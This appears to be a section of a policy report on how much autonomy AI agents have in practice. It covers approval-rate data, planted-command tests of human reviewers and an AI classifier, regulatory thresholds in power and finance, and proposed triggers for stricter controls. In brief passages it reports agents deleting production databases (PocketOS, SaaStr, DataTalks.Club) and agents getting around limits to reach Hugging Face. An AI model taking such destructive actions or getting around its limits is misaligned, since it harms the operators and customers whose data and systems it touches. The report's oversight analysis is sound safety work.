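Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's Claude models. A tool call is a single request by an agent to use a tool, for example to run a command or send a message. The researchers could not read customers' data because of privacy rules, so they had Claude classify each call from the surrounding text and checked its judgements against internal data where they could.

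About 73 per cent of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

That is still 8,000 irreversible actions in every million. If people were involved in 73 per cent of those too, about 2,200 would have had nobody involved. The article reports the two shares separately, so the real number could be anything from none to all 8,000. People may well watch irreversible actions more closely than others, which would put the number below 2,200.

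The 0.8 per cent includes emails to customers, which are usually harmless, and leaves out harmful actions that someone can later reverse, so it does not measure the share of dangerous actions.

Claude's classification errors also matter more for a rare category. If it wrongly marked 0.4 per cent of the reversible actions as irreversible, those mistakes would make up half of the 8,000. If it missed half of the irreversible actions, the true number would be closer to 16,000. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

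Nearly half of the calls in the sample are for programming, so the sample is most informative about that work. It also mixes real work with tests. One group of calls involved agents trading cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of the trades took place. Use also seems mostly ordinary at Perplexity, an AI search company, where productivity and learning tasks dominated in a 2025 analysis that Anthropic cites.

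The article reports the sample size but not the total number of actions, so it can't provide the failure rate missing from the incident datasets.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent.

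Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrusted the agent from the start may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. And many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent).

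Whether people can watch an agent instead of approving its actions in advance depends on how quickly it can do harm. A programmer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the file. Watching would hardly have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

People also supervise complex tasks less than simple ones. On the simplest tasks, 87 per cent of customers' tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex. The longest Claude Code turns grew longer between October 2025 and January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, though it has since fallen somewhat. The median turn was only about 45 seconds.

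### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This could be because the agent rarely asks for anything bad, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it.

The approval rate can't distinguish the two. Suppose two people each review 1,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous.

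| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Inattentive | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% |

To tell these reviewers apart, a company needs to know what share of dangerous requests each one rejects. It can measure this by planting some, as airports do when they test baggage screeners with fake weapons. The time spent on each request also helps, since nobody can assess a 20-line command in half a second.

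Anthropic ran a test of this kind. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users reject 3 per cent of all requests. The two groups do different work, but the 5 and 3 per cent rates are close enough to suggest that tired reviewers barely distinguish dangerous commands from routine ones.

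In the earlier example, wrong actions cost a firm an average of $200,000 a day, and a hard limit reduced this to $10,000. An approver who catches 5 per cent of wrong actions would stop one about every 400 days, which would reduce the loss only to $190,000 a day.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human approval would have raised the total to 943, an increase of less than one percentage point.

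Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had nothing at stake, and an engineer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real use may look routine to a reviewer who doesn't know which system it will affect.

Among real user sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4 per cent did. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in general.

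Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than concern about danger, but they show that people read plans more carefully than individual commands.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. The study published in February predates this change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but its experiment suggests that such reviews will help little if the reviewer has already clicked through 50 other requests that day.

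### What financial firms report

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It found that 52 per cent were adopting AI agents, made up of 29 per cent that were only piloting them and 23 per cent that had gone further.

The firms were volunteers recruited through partner organisations and LinkedIn, and those keen on AI were probably more likely to answer. They included 203 fintechs (technology-based finance companies) and 149 traditional institutions. More than a third of the firms had fewer than 50 employees. Fintechs ran more pilots, but fuller deployment was almost as common among traditional institutions (23 per cent) as among fintechs (25 per cent).

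The survey doesn't show what authority the agents had, so a bank whose agent sorts emails counts the same as one whose agent releases payments. The report's figures on uses, such as process automation (79 per cent) and fraud detection (57 per cent), cover all AI, not just agents. According to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work.

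*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), is more informative about how much authority agents have. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) gives the main results. 80 per cent of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. Most agents recommended actions that people then decided on and carried out. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10 per cent of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

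The findings on agents rest on 105 full responses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so 2 per cent is about two firms. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62 per cent of all the systems that firms rated as highly important, so the amount of risk those two firms represent would depend greatly on whether they were large banks or small brokers.

The 2024 edition of the UK survey also produced a figure of 2 per cent, but this was the share of AI uses that involved fully autonomous decisions, according to the technology news site The Stack. Suppose 100 firms have 50 uses each, and 100 of those 5,000 uses are fully autonomous. The share of firms with a fully autonomous system could be anywhere from 2 per cent to 100 per cent, depending on how those uses are distributed. The matching figures therefore don't show that autonomy has stayed the same.

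Another survey seems to contradict the UK result. CIO Dive reports that the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found in June 2026 that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 per cent of those gave the agents autonomy. That would be about 58 per cent of all firms, compared with 2 per cent in the UK. The most likely explanation is that the surveys define autonomy differently. An agent that schedules meetings without asking has some autonomy, but few people would call that autonomy broad. The UK survey is more useful here because it specifically mentions trades and payments, although its sample is small.

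Other accounts also describe firms as cautious about using AI to trade. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported little evidence of generative AI being used for fully autonomous trading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to ifeng's *Three concerns about AI trading are in plain view* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. This claim presumably covers newer AI systems, not conventional trading algorithms.

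An agent that only makes recommendations can still affect millions of payments. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes a large bank whose agent looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts review every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20 per cent. But once an analyst approves a rule, conventional automation can apply it to millions of payments, so one careless approval could block many customers' cards. The case study doesn't give the share of bad rules that the analysts catch, which would be a better measure of the risk than the fact that every rule needs their approval.

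The UK survey also suggests that firms could be exposed to the same faults because they share suppliers. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the highly important AI systems, and the three largest suppliers of model access accounted for 54 per cent of model-access relationships, according to Lewis Silkin. Most agents only make recommendations, so people at each firm have a chance to reject bad advice from a shared model, but they would lose that chance if the firms let the agents act alone.

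### Power, water and cloud systems

A survey of utilities would have to distinguish AI that recommends actions from AI that takes them. Suppose 60 of 100 power companies say they use AI in their control rooms. Fifty might use it only to forecast demand, nine might have an agent that recommends switching operations, and one might let an agent open breakers on its own. The survey could correctly report that 60 per cent use AI, but most of the risk would come from the one company whose agent can open breakers.

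CISA's guidance that language models typically run at the office levels of industrial networks describes normal practice, but it doesn't count the exceptions.

Anthropic's logs are also poorly suited to finding the exceptions. To protect privacy, the researchers left out groups of actions that came from only a few customers. If three utilities let agents operate breakers, their commands would probably not appear as a group. The logs contain a group of agents deploying fixes to live web applications. Claude rated these deployments an average of 3.6 out of 10 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy, but a few of them could be much riskier than the average.

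None of these logs or surveys counts the agents that can act alone on a critical system. A useful survey would ask each operator which changes an agent can make to a live system without anyone's approval, how many it made in the past year, and how many the operator had to reverse. Reports of near misses would also help. According to Legal 500, the FCA plans to extend its incident-reporting rules to cover significant near misses involving AI.

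Even honest answers could be wrong, because an operator may not know what its agents can reach, as the PocketOS case showed.

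## Where existing laws and standards draw the line

Most binding rules on automated systems are older than AI agents. They apply to an agent only when it works through a system they already cover, such as a power plant's controls or a broker's connection to an exchange. The rules also have different triggers, including the megawatts at risk, the money at stake, the reliability required of a safety device, and what the software does.

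### Megawatts and minutes on the grid

Under the definition in the Federal Register (2013), NERC's cybersecurity standards for the North American grid cover a device if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm grid equipment within 15 minutes of when the device is needed, fails to operate or operates wrongly.

Size then determines how strict the requirements are. NERC's *CIP-002-8* rates systems as low, medium or high impact, and these are its main numerical limits:

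| What the system controls | Limit | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Generating units at one plant | 1,500 MW or more that a shared system could affect within 15 minutes | Medium |
| Automatic load shedding that no operator starts | 300 MW or more under one control system | Medium |
| Control centre for a company's power plants | 1,500 MW or more in total | Medium |
| Control centre for transmission lines | More than 6,000 points | Medium |
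| Control centre that balances supply and demand | 1,500 MW or more | Medium |
| Control centre that balances supply and demand | 3,000 MW or more | High |

Some facilities get a medium or high impact rating for other reasons. For example, the control centre of a reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across several utilities, is high impact whatever its size.

Suppose a plant has three 600 MW units, or 1,800 MW in total. A controller that runs only one unit stays below the limit. A controller for the cooling water that all three units share is medium impact, because it could shut them all down within minutes. A third controller runs the coal conveyor, and the plant keeps four hours of coal beyond it. Stopping the conveyor would not affect the grid within 15 minutes, so its controller probably falls outside the standard altogether, even though an AI agent in charge of it could shut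 down the whole plant once that coal ran out.

The 15-minute test is reasonable for harm that people will notice. Somebody at the plant would probably see the stopped conveyor and have hours to restart it. The test works less well for harm that stays hidden, such as corruption in a backup that engineers discover only when they need to restore from it.

The points in the table depend on the voltage of each line that a control centre monitors and controls. A line between 300 and 499 kilovolts is worth 1,300 points, so a centre with four of them has 5,200 points and one with five has 6,500. Only the second is medium impact, because the threshold is 6,000. NERC chose that threshold after a field test, which FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) describes. (FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, approves NERC's standards in the United States.) The test simulated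 trouble at 22 companies, some above 6,000 points and some below, and found no effect on the grid that would merit a medium rating at any of them. The threshold is therefore a cautious line between larger and smaller centres, and the test didn't find that serious harm starts there.

These limits apply to the total megawatts under one control centre, so a company that runs thirty 50 MW solar plants from one room reaches 1,500 MW. If thirty companies each run one such plant with the same AI model, no rule requires their megawatts to be added together, so the standard could miss a shared flaw like the one in the Blue Cut event.

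The version now in force, CIP-002-5.1a, has the same 1,500 MW and 15-minute tests for power plants but not the 6,000-point limit. The new version takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards. NERC submitted the new version in December 2024, so a fairly small change will have taken three and a half years, during which an AI developer may release several generations of a model.

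NERC's standards are legally binding on about 1,673 US companies and public bodies, by FERC's count. For medium and high impact systems, the cybersecurity standards cover areas such as staff training, access, changes to settings, recovery plans and suppliers. An AI agent with access to such a system would have to work within those controls. But the standards mainly protect systems against intrusion and misuse, and don't require a person to approve what an authorised agent does.

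Operators may also gain more room for exceptions. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved eleven revised standards in which some requirements apply only "per system capability". Today, an operator has to apply for an exception if a device cannot perform a required step. Under the revised standards, an operator that can show this may choose an equally effective alternative itself. FERC worried that nobody would know how often operators used this option, so it ordered NERC to write criteria, make operators report each use and send FERC an annual summary. Without that order, an operator could have decided privately that a supplier's sealed AI product could not meet a requirement.

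### What counts as a major incident at a bank

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer failures to their regulators. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major" and is binding throughout the EU.

An incident must affect critical services. It is then major if an intruder has gained access that may lead to data losses, or if it meets at least two of these six conditions:

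- *Clients and transactions:* it affects more than 10 per cent of the clients using the service, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30 per cent of the financial counterparts involved, or more than 10 per cent of the daily average number or value of transactions. Harm to a client or counterpart that the firm has identified as important also counts.
- *Reputation:* the media report it, different clients complain repeatedly, or the firm is likely to breach its regulatory duties or lose enough clients to affect its business.
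- *Time:* it lasts more than 24 hours, or a service that supports a critical function is down for more than 2 hours.
- *Geography:* it has an impact in two or more member states.
- *Data:* lost, altered or exposed data harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.
- *Cost:* it costs the firm more than €100,000, or probably will.

Suppose an AI agent at a bank changes a setting and blocks 12 per cent of a normal day's payments for 90 minutes. The bank spends €80,000 fixing the problem, and only customers in one country notice. The incident meets the condition on transactions but no other, so it is not major. If a newspaper then covers the incident, it meets a second condition and the bank must report it, even though the agent did the same damage.

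Press coverage is a sensible criterion for deciding which incidents a regulator should hear about, since it can itself start a panic, but a poor one for deciding how much authority to give an agent, because nobody knows beforehand what the press will cover. DORA's test also looks at what went wrong with computer systems, so a bad trade that an agent placed through software that was working normally might not count as an incident.

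The regulation requires a firm to report smaller incidents as a single major incident if they have the same apparent cause, happen at least twice in six months and together pass the test for a major incident. Very small firms are exempt from this rule. The rule only combines incidents within a firm, so it would not by itself reveal that 100 firms share a faulty model. A regulator that receives all their reports would be much better placed to notice than any of the firms.

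### Money limits and the power to cancel

Finance has the clearest example of a hard limit required by law. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), known as the market access rule, requires a US broker to have controls reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The limit applies to the total, so if a customer's limit is $50 million and its orders already come to $49.8 million, the broker has to reject another order for $300,000, however ordinary it looks.

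The broker must also screen for orders that are too large, wrongly priced or apparently duplicated. The rule sets no dollar limit, because a sensible limit for a large bank would be useless at a small firm, so each broker chooses its own. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

These financial controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's AI agent can't raise its own limit, whatever its instructions or reasoning. The protection is weaker for an agent that the broker runs itself. If the broker let that agent change limits, the controls would arguably still be under the broker's control, even though the agent could remove them.

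A required limit also protects nobody if the firm sets it badly, as Knight Capital's loss under this rule showed. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, lists faults that examiners still find. Some firms set limits that are unreasonable for their business or can't show how they chose them. Some raise limits during the day without requiring approval, or fail to make sure temporary increases end. Others run several separate controls and never consider the total. FINRA's list doesn't show how common each fault is, but an AI agent that tests limits thousands of times a day would find a loose one sooner than a person would.

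Article 12 of the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which Britain has copied in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, also requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue where it trades. The firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, describes the ability to cancel orders as essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

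The power to cancel orders doesn't undo completed trades, and it saves time only after someone notices a problem. At Citigroup in 2022, a perfect cancel button could have saved only some of the last few minutes, because the trader was unaware for most of the time that anything was wrong. Cancelling everything can also do harm, as in the Flash Crash, when many firms withdrew their offers to buy at about the same time and prices fell further.

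ESMA (2026) published a briefing in February to help national supervisors apply the trading rules consistently. ESMA expects a firm to be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. The law firm adds that the briefing draws on a review of firms' controls that followed the 2022 crash in Nordic share prices.

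The testing requirements described in CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* may be the most relevant to agents. Firms must test an algorithm again after any change that may alter its behaviour or risk, and a stress test must show that the system can handle twice the volume of the previous six months. A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains solely responsible for it. If a trading agent runs on an outside company's language model, an update to the model could easily alter the agent's behaviour. The firm would then have to test the agent again, so it would need to know about the update first. ESMA's briefing is guidance for supervisors, but the trading rules behind it are binding.

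### How reliable a safety device must be

In chemical plants and refineries, engineers work out how reliable a protection must be from how often a dangerous situation will arise and how often they can tolerate an accident. The international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 express the required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL). For protection that is seldom needed, each level is a range for the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the device fails when it is needed.

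| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once every ten years, and the company will tolerate an explosion once every 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown must then fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed (10 ÷ 5,000 = 0.002), which is SIL 2.

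Next, the engineers check whether the equipment is good enough. The shutdown might consist of one valve that jams unnoticed about once in 250 years and that staff test every year. A jam can happen at any point between two tests, so on average the valve stays jammed for half a year before a test reveals it. The valve is therefore out of order for 0.5 ÷ 250 = 0.002 of the time, which just meets the target. Testing every six months would halve that figure.

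An AI agent could change this calculation without touching the valve. If it runs the reactor closer to its limits, so that the pressure rises dangerously once a year, the same valve allows an explosion about once every 500 years. To get back to one every 5,000 years, the company needs a failure probability of 0.0002, which is SIL 3. The standards can therefore be useful without mentioning agents. The company has to recalculate when an agent changes how often dangerous conditions arise, which requires knowing the new frequency.

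Using the agent as the safety device would be much harder to justify. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails in no more than 1 in 500 emergencies, engineers would need to test it in about 1,500 realistic emergencies without a failure. They would have to repeat the tests after any update that could change its behaviour. IEC 61511 lets engineers assume that ordinary control software, outside the certified safety system, reduces a risk by a factor of ten at most. That limit would normally apply to an AI agent that helps to run the plant.

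Both standards are voluntary in themselves, though regulators often treat them as good engineering practice, and a contract or permit can make them compulsory.

### The job that the AI does

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act sets no size threshold in megawatts or euros, so a village waterworks and a national grid fall into the same category.

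The Act's term "safety component" is difficult to apply. The definition covers a part that performs a safety function, and also a part whose failure would endanger people or property. An agent that adjusts the chlorine in drinking water seems to fit the second description. But the Act's introductory text describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and that it doesn't need in order to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. On that reading, the pressure monitor is high-risk, while an agent that runs the pumps might not be, although the agent could do more damage. The broader reading seems better because the definition carries more legal weight than the introductory text, but a company that prefers the narrow reading could cite that text.

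Other agents are more clearly outside this category. The Act's introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity. An agent that deletes a company's sales database also falls outside, because it doesn't directly endanger anyone's safety. In finance, the Act's high-risk list covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or prices their life and health insurance, but not AI that trades or releases payments. The list therefore omits the finance systems that rank third in the earlier table of dangerous systems.

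For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, automatic logs and a design that lets a person oversee and stop the system. The EU has postponed these binding duties for infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 has a simpler trigger. It applies when an AI system covered by the law controls a critical infrastructure facility "in whole or in part", so it would plausibly apply to an AI agent that opens breakers. But the organisation using the AI only has to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The law sets no limit on what the agent may do, and it lets the organisation write the policy after the AI is in use.

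### Guidance for AI and agents

Official guidance comes closer to addressing how much authority an agent should have, but compliance is voluntary. In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published principles for using AI in operational technology. CISA's advice on industrial networks, discussed earlier, comes from this document. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, justify using it, keep people responsible for safety and plan for the AI to fail without causing harm. They set no numerical threshold above which an operator should keep a person in charge.

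*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, specifically covers AI agents. In one example, the trigger is a permission that the agent doesn't need, which lets it delete the firewall logs, so the case would fall below every megawatt and money limit above.

The Financial Stability Board's 2026 report on AI in finance also has no legal force, though national regulators can turn its recommendations into rules. The Bank of England has said that human review of every agent action is unlikely to be workable. Tired approvers in Anthropic's test missed nearly all the dangerous commands, which supports this view. A law that only required a person to approve every action could be easy to enforce but have little effect.

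### Evidence from trading halts

Trading halts offer some of the best evidence on whether automatic limits work, because exchanges have used them for decades. They are conventional automation, and their record is mixed.

The five-second pause in the Flash Crash is the most encouraging case, since prices stopped falling almost as soon as trading paused. In March 2020, US share prices fell by 7 per cent on four days, triggering a 15-minute market-wide halt each time. Prices did not reach the second limit, a 13 per cent fall, on any of those days. This is consistent with the halts having calmed people down, but we can't know what prices would have done without them.

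In China, a similar rule lasted less than a week. From the start of January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. The authorities suspended the rule the next day.

The small gap between the two limits probably made things worse. When trading pauses after a 5 per cent fall, investors know that a further 2 per cent fall will prevent them from selling until the next day, so they have a reason to sell at once. If many investors do so, their selling causes the closure they fear. Economists call this the magnet effect. But Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the fall the rule caused.

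Halts in single shares can also distort the prices of exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and are themselves traded like shares. If a fund's holdings are worth $50 but its price drops to $40, a trader can normally profit by buying the fund and selling the shares it holds, which pushes the two prices back together. When some of those shares are halted, the trader can't sell them or be sure what they are worth, and so stays away. The fund's price falls further, and the fund may then be halted too. On the morning of 24 August 2015, halts in many US shares and funds made this trading harder, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

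A halt therefore works best when everything that depends on the halted item either stops with it or can run without it. The same is true of a limit that shuts down an AI agent. For example, a spending cap that stops an agent overnight prevents a large bill, but it may cause an outage if that agent was keeping a company's servers cool.

In the cases discussed here, limits that reject a single bad action have a better record than halts. At Citigroup, such limits blocked more than half of the mistaken order, with no sign of harm to anyone else. Unlike a halt, which changes what everyone in the market can do, a rejected order leaves the market as it was.

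### The triggers compared

In the last column of the table, "caught" means the rule would apply to an agent's work, even if the rule doesn't mention AI. None of these rules would have required stricter controls on the agents that deleted the databases of PocketOS, SaaStr and DataTalks.Club, because the companies had too little to do with power, water or regulated finance.

| Rule | Trigger | Number | Binding? | Would an AI agent be caught? |
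|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's CIP-002 | Harm to the grid if a system fails or someone misuses it | 15 minutes, with limits such as 1,500 MW | Yes | Yes, if it works through a covered system |
| EU incident test under DORA | Damage from a computer failure at a financial firm | Two of six conditions, such as 10% of clients or €100,000 | Yes, but it requires a report, not a limit | Only after the damage |
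| US market access rule | Orders sent to a market through a broker | The broker sets its own limits | Yes | Yes, for securities orders |
| EU and UK duty to cancel orders | Algorithmic trading by an investment firm | Any or all unexecuted orders, immediately | Yes | Yes, if it trades for such a firm |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Need for a safety device in an industrial process | Failure in 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 demands | Only through a law, permit or contract | Yes, as a safety device or a source of danger |
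| EU AI Act, infrastructure category | AI as a safety component | None | From 2 December 2027 | Probably, if its failure endangers people or property |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | AI control of critical infrastructure | None | Yes, in Montana | Probably, but it requires only a policy |
| Nine-agency principles | AI in operational technology | None | No | Yes |
| Australian-led guidance on agents | Use of AI agents | None | No | Yes |
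| Financial Stability Board's report | AI in finance | None | No | Yes |

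## How to set a threshold for stricter controls on AI agents

No existing law or standard sets a general threshold for agents that can delete data, release payments or adjust a power grid, so an organisation that uses them has to choose its own. It must first decide what to measure. The main candidates are the agent's autonomy, the model's capability, each individual action, the amount at stake and the system the agent can change.

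### Five possible triggers

An agent that works longer without review has more chances to go wrong, which is the best argument for using autonomy as the trigger. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this point with the same formula that Shu and Wei use for irreversible losses. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step, the chance of at least one harmful action is 9.5 per cent over 100 steps and 18.1 per cent over 200. (The paper claims that doubling the steps more than doubles the risk, but by its own formula the risk slightly less than doubles.)

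The formula counts harmful actions but doesn't measure how much damage they do. An agent that sorts alerts all night can take thousands of unreviewed steps and do little harm, while one that opens a single breaker can black out a town. Autonomy also has separate parts, which *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) identifies as the freedom to reason, to select the options that a person sees, and to act. An agent with no freedom to act can still steer a decision by showing the approver two suppliers and leaving out a cheaper third.

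Capability matters because a stronger model may find a way around limits that would stop a weaker one, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached Hugging Face. But the same model can need very different controls in different jobs. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) gives the example of a bank that must be able to explain and review each refusal if it lets a credit agent refuse loans, not just summarise applicants' files. Weaker models can also be more dangerous, as in the mock-up of the Lobstar Wilde case, where only the older model overpaid. Operators therefore have good reason to retest an agent's limits when its model changes, but the choice of model is a poor basis for setting those limits.

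Many proposals classify single actions, which is more precise. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes:

| Class | Can someone undo the action? | Default authority |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | There is nothing to undo | Act |
| R1 | Yes, the agent's side can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Nearly, through a further step at a known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
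| R3 | Only with another person's help or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | No | Never act alone |

Assigning actions to these classes is hard. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 software tools with AI help. Sufi then rated 148 of them, again with AI help, and matched the draft in only 75 cases. Most of the other ratings were stricter than the draft. The right class can also change after the action. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit, but it also erased any edits a colleague had made in the meantime.

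*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) scores repairs to cloud services by combining reversibility with reach. By default, an agent may carry out any repair that scores at least 0.6:

score = 1 − (reach ÷ largest reach among the options) × (1 − reversibility)

Reversibility ranges from 0 to 1, with 0.10 for a restart and 0.90 for a configuration rollback. The formula can give strange results because it only compares an action's reach with that of the other options. Restarting one test server scores 0.10 and needs human review if it is the only option, but scores 0.91 and can go ahead if another option has ten times the reach. A configuration rollback never scores below 0.90, so an agent could roll one back worldwide without human review. Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's loss by taking a similar step, removing new code from seven working servers.

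Transaction amounts are easy to measure, and a separate system can enforce a limit on them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) would automate small payments for pre-approved services but refer unusual amounts, new payees and permission changes to a person. But amounts don't measure the harm from actions that involve no payment, such as PocketOS's agent deleting the database. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents handle risk, therefore treats the size of a transfer separately from the number of people affected, the other systems that depend on the target, and reversibility.

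The remaining option is to base the threshold on the system that the agent has authority over. An organisation can assess that system before the agent acts, and the assessment doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Shu and Wei take this approach when they bar AI from directly controlling critical resources. But one cloud account may hold a live database and hundreds of disposable test copies, and a rule that treats them alike will either block useful work or allow dangerous work. The approach also fails if the organisation is wrong about what the agent can reach.

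### Proposals that combine triggers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires an agent to ask a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. The first test is weak if the agent estimates its own chance of success, because it may guess wrongly, as PocketOS's agent apparently did.

In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026), who works at IBM, proposes four levels of control for AI agents in banks. They range from letting the agent act alone to banning the action, depending on the risk and the amount involved. Goujon also proposes that people be able to undo any autonomous action within five minutes. The five-minute limit is a design target, not a measured result, and Goujon leaves the specific amounts for later work.

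*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which covers software security, gives the most detailed rule. The rule is based on an action's consequences, its reversibility, the time available, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the agent. If a person needs longer to review an action than the situation allows, the organisation must either set limits in advance that only people may change, or not automate the action.

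Ghanem's rule describes autonomy within limits as suitable for reversible actions, but it also allows an irreversible action if there is an independent check and no time for review. This leaves a gap, because Xia's grid experiments showed that a check can approve unsafe actions when its data is wrong.

### A threshold built from the evidence

The threshold below is original to this report and combines these proposals with the evidence in earlier sections. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested it on a live system.

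It applies to a permission, meaning everything that a set of credentials lets an agent do to a system, including by repeating small actions. The agent needs stricter controls if any of these conditions holds for the worst mistake it could make:

1. People would need longer to intervene than the mistake would take to do harm.
2. Nobody could restore the earlier state within a stated time.
3. The mistake's reach would pass a stated limit.
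4. Many operators use the same model for the same function, and their combined reach would pass a limit for the whole system.

The organisation also sets a *floor*, a loss small enough to accept without an investigation, and ignores any harm below it. Without a floor, every email would need approval, because sending one can't be undone.

Restoration needs a strict definition. Waghmare and Sufi require that someone has saved the complete earlier state, that the agent's side has the authority to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Their file tests suggest adding that the restoration must not destroy later work. The organisation should also have practised and timed the restoration.

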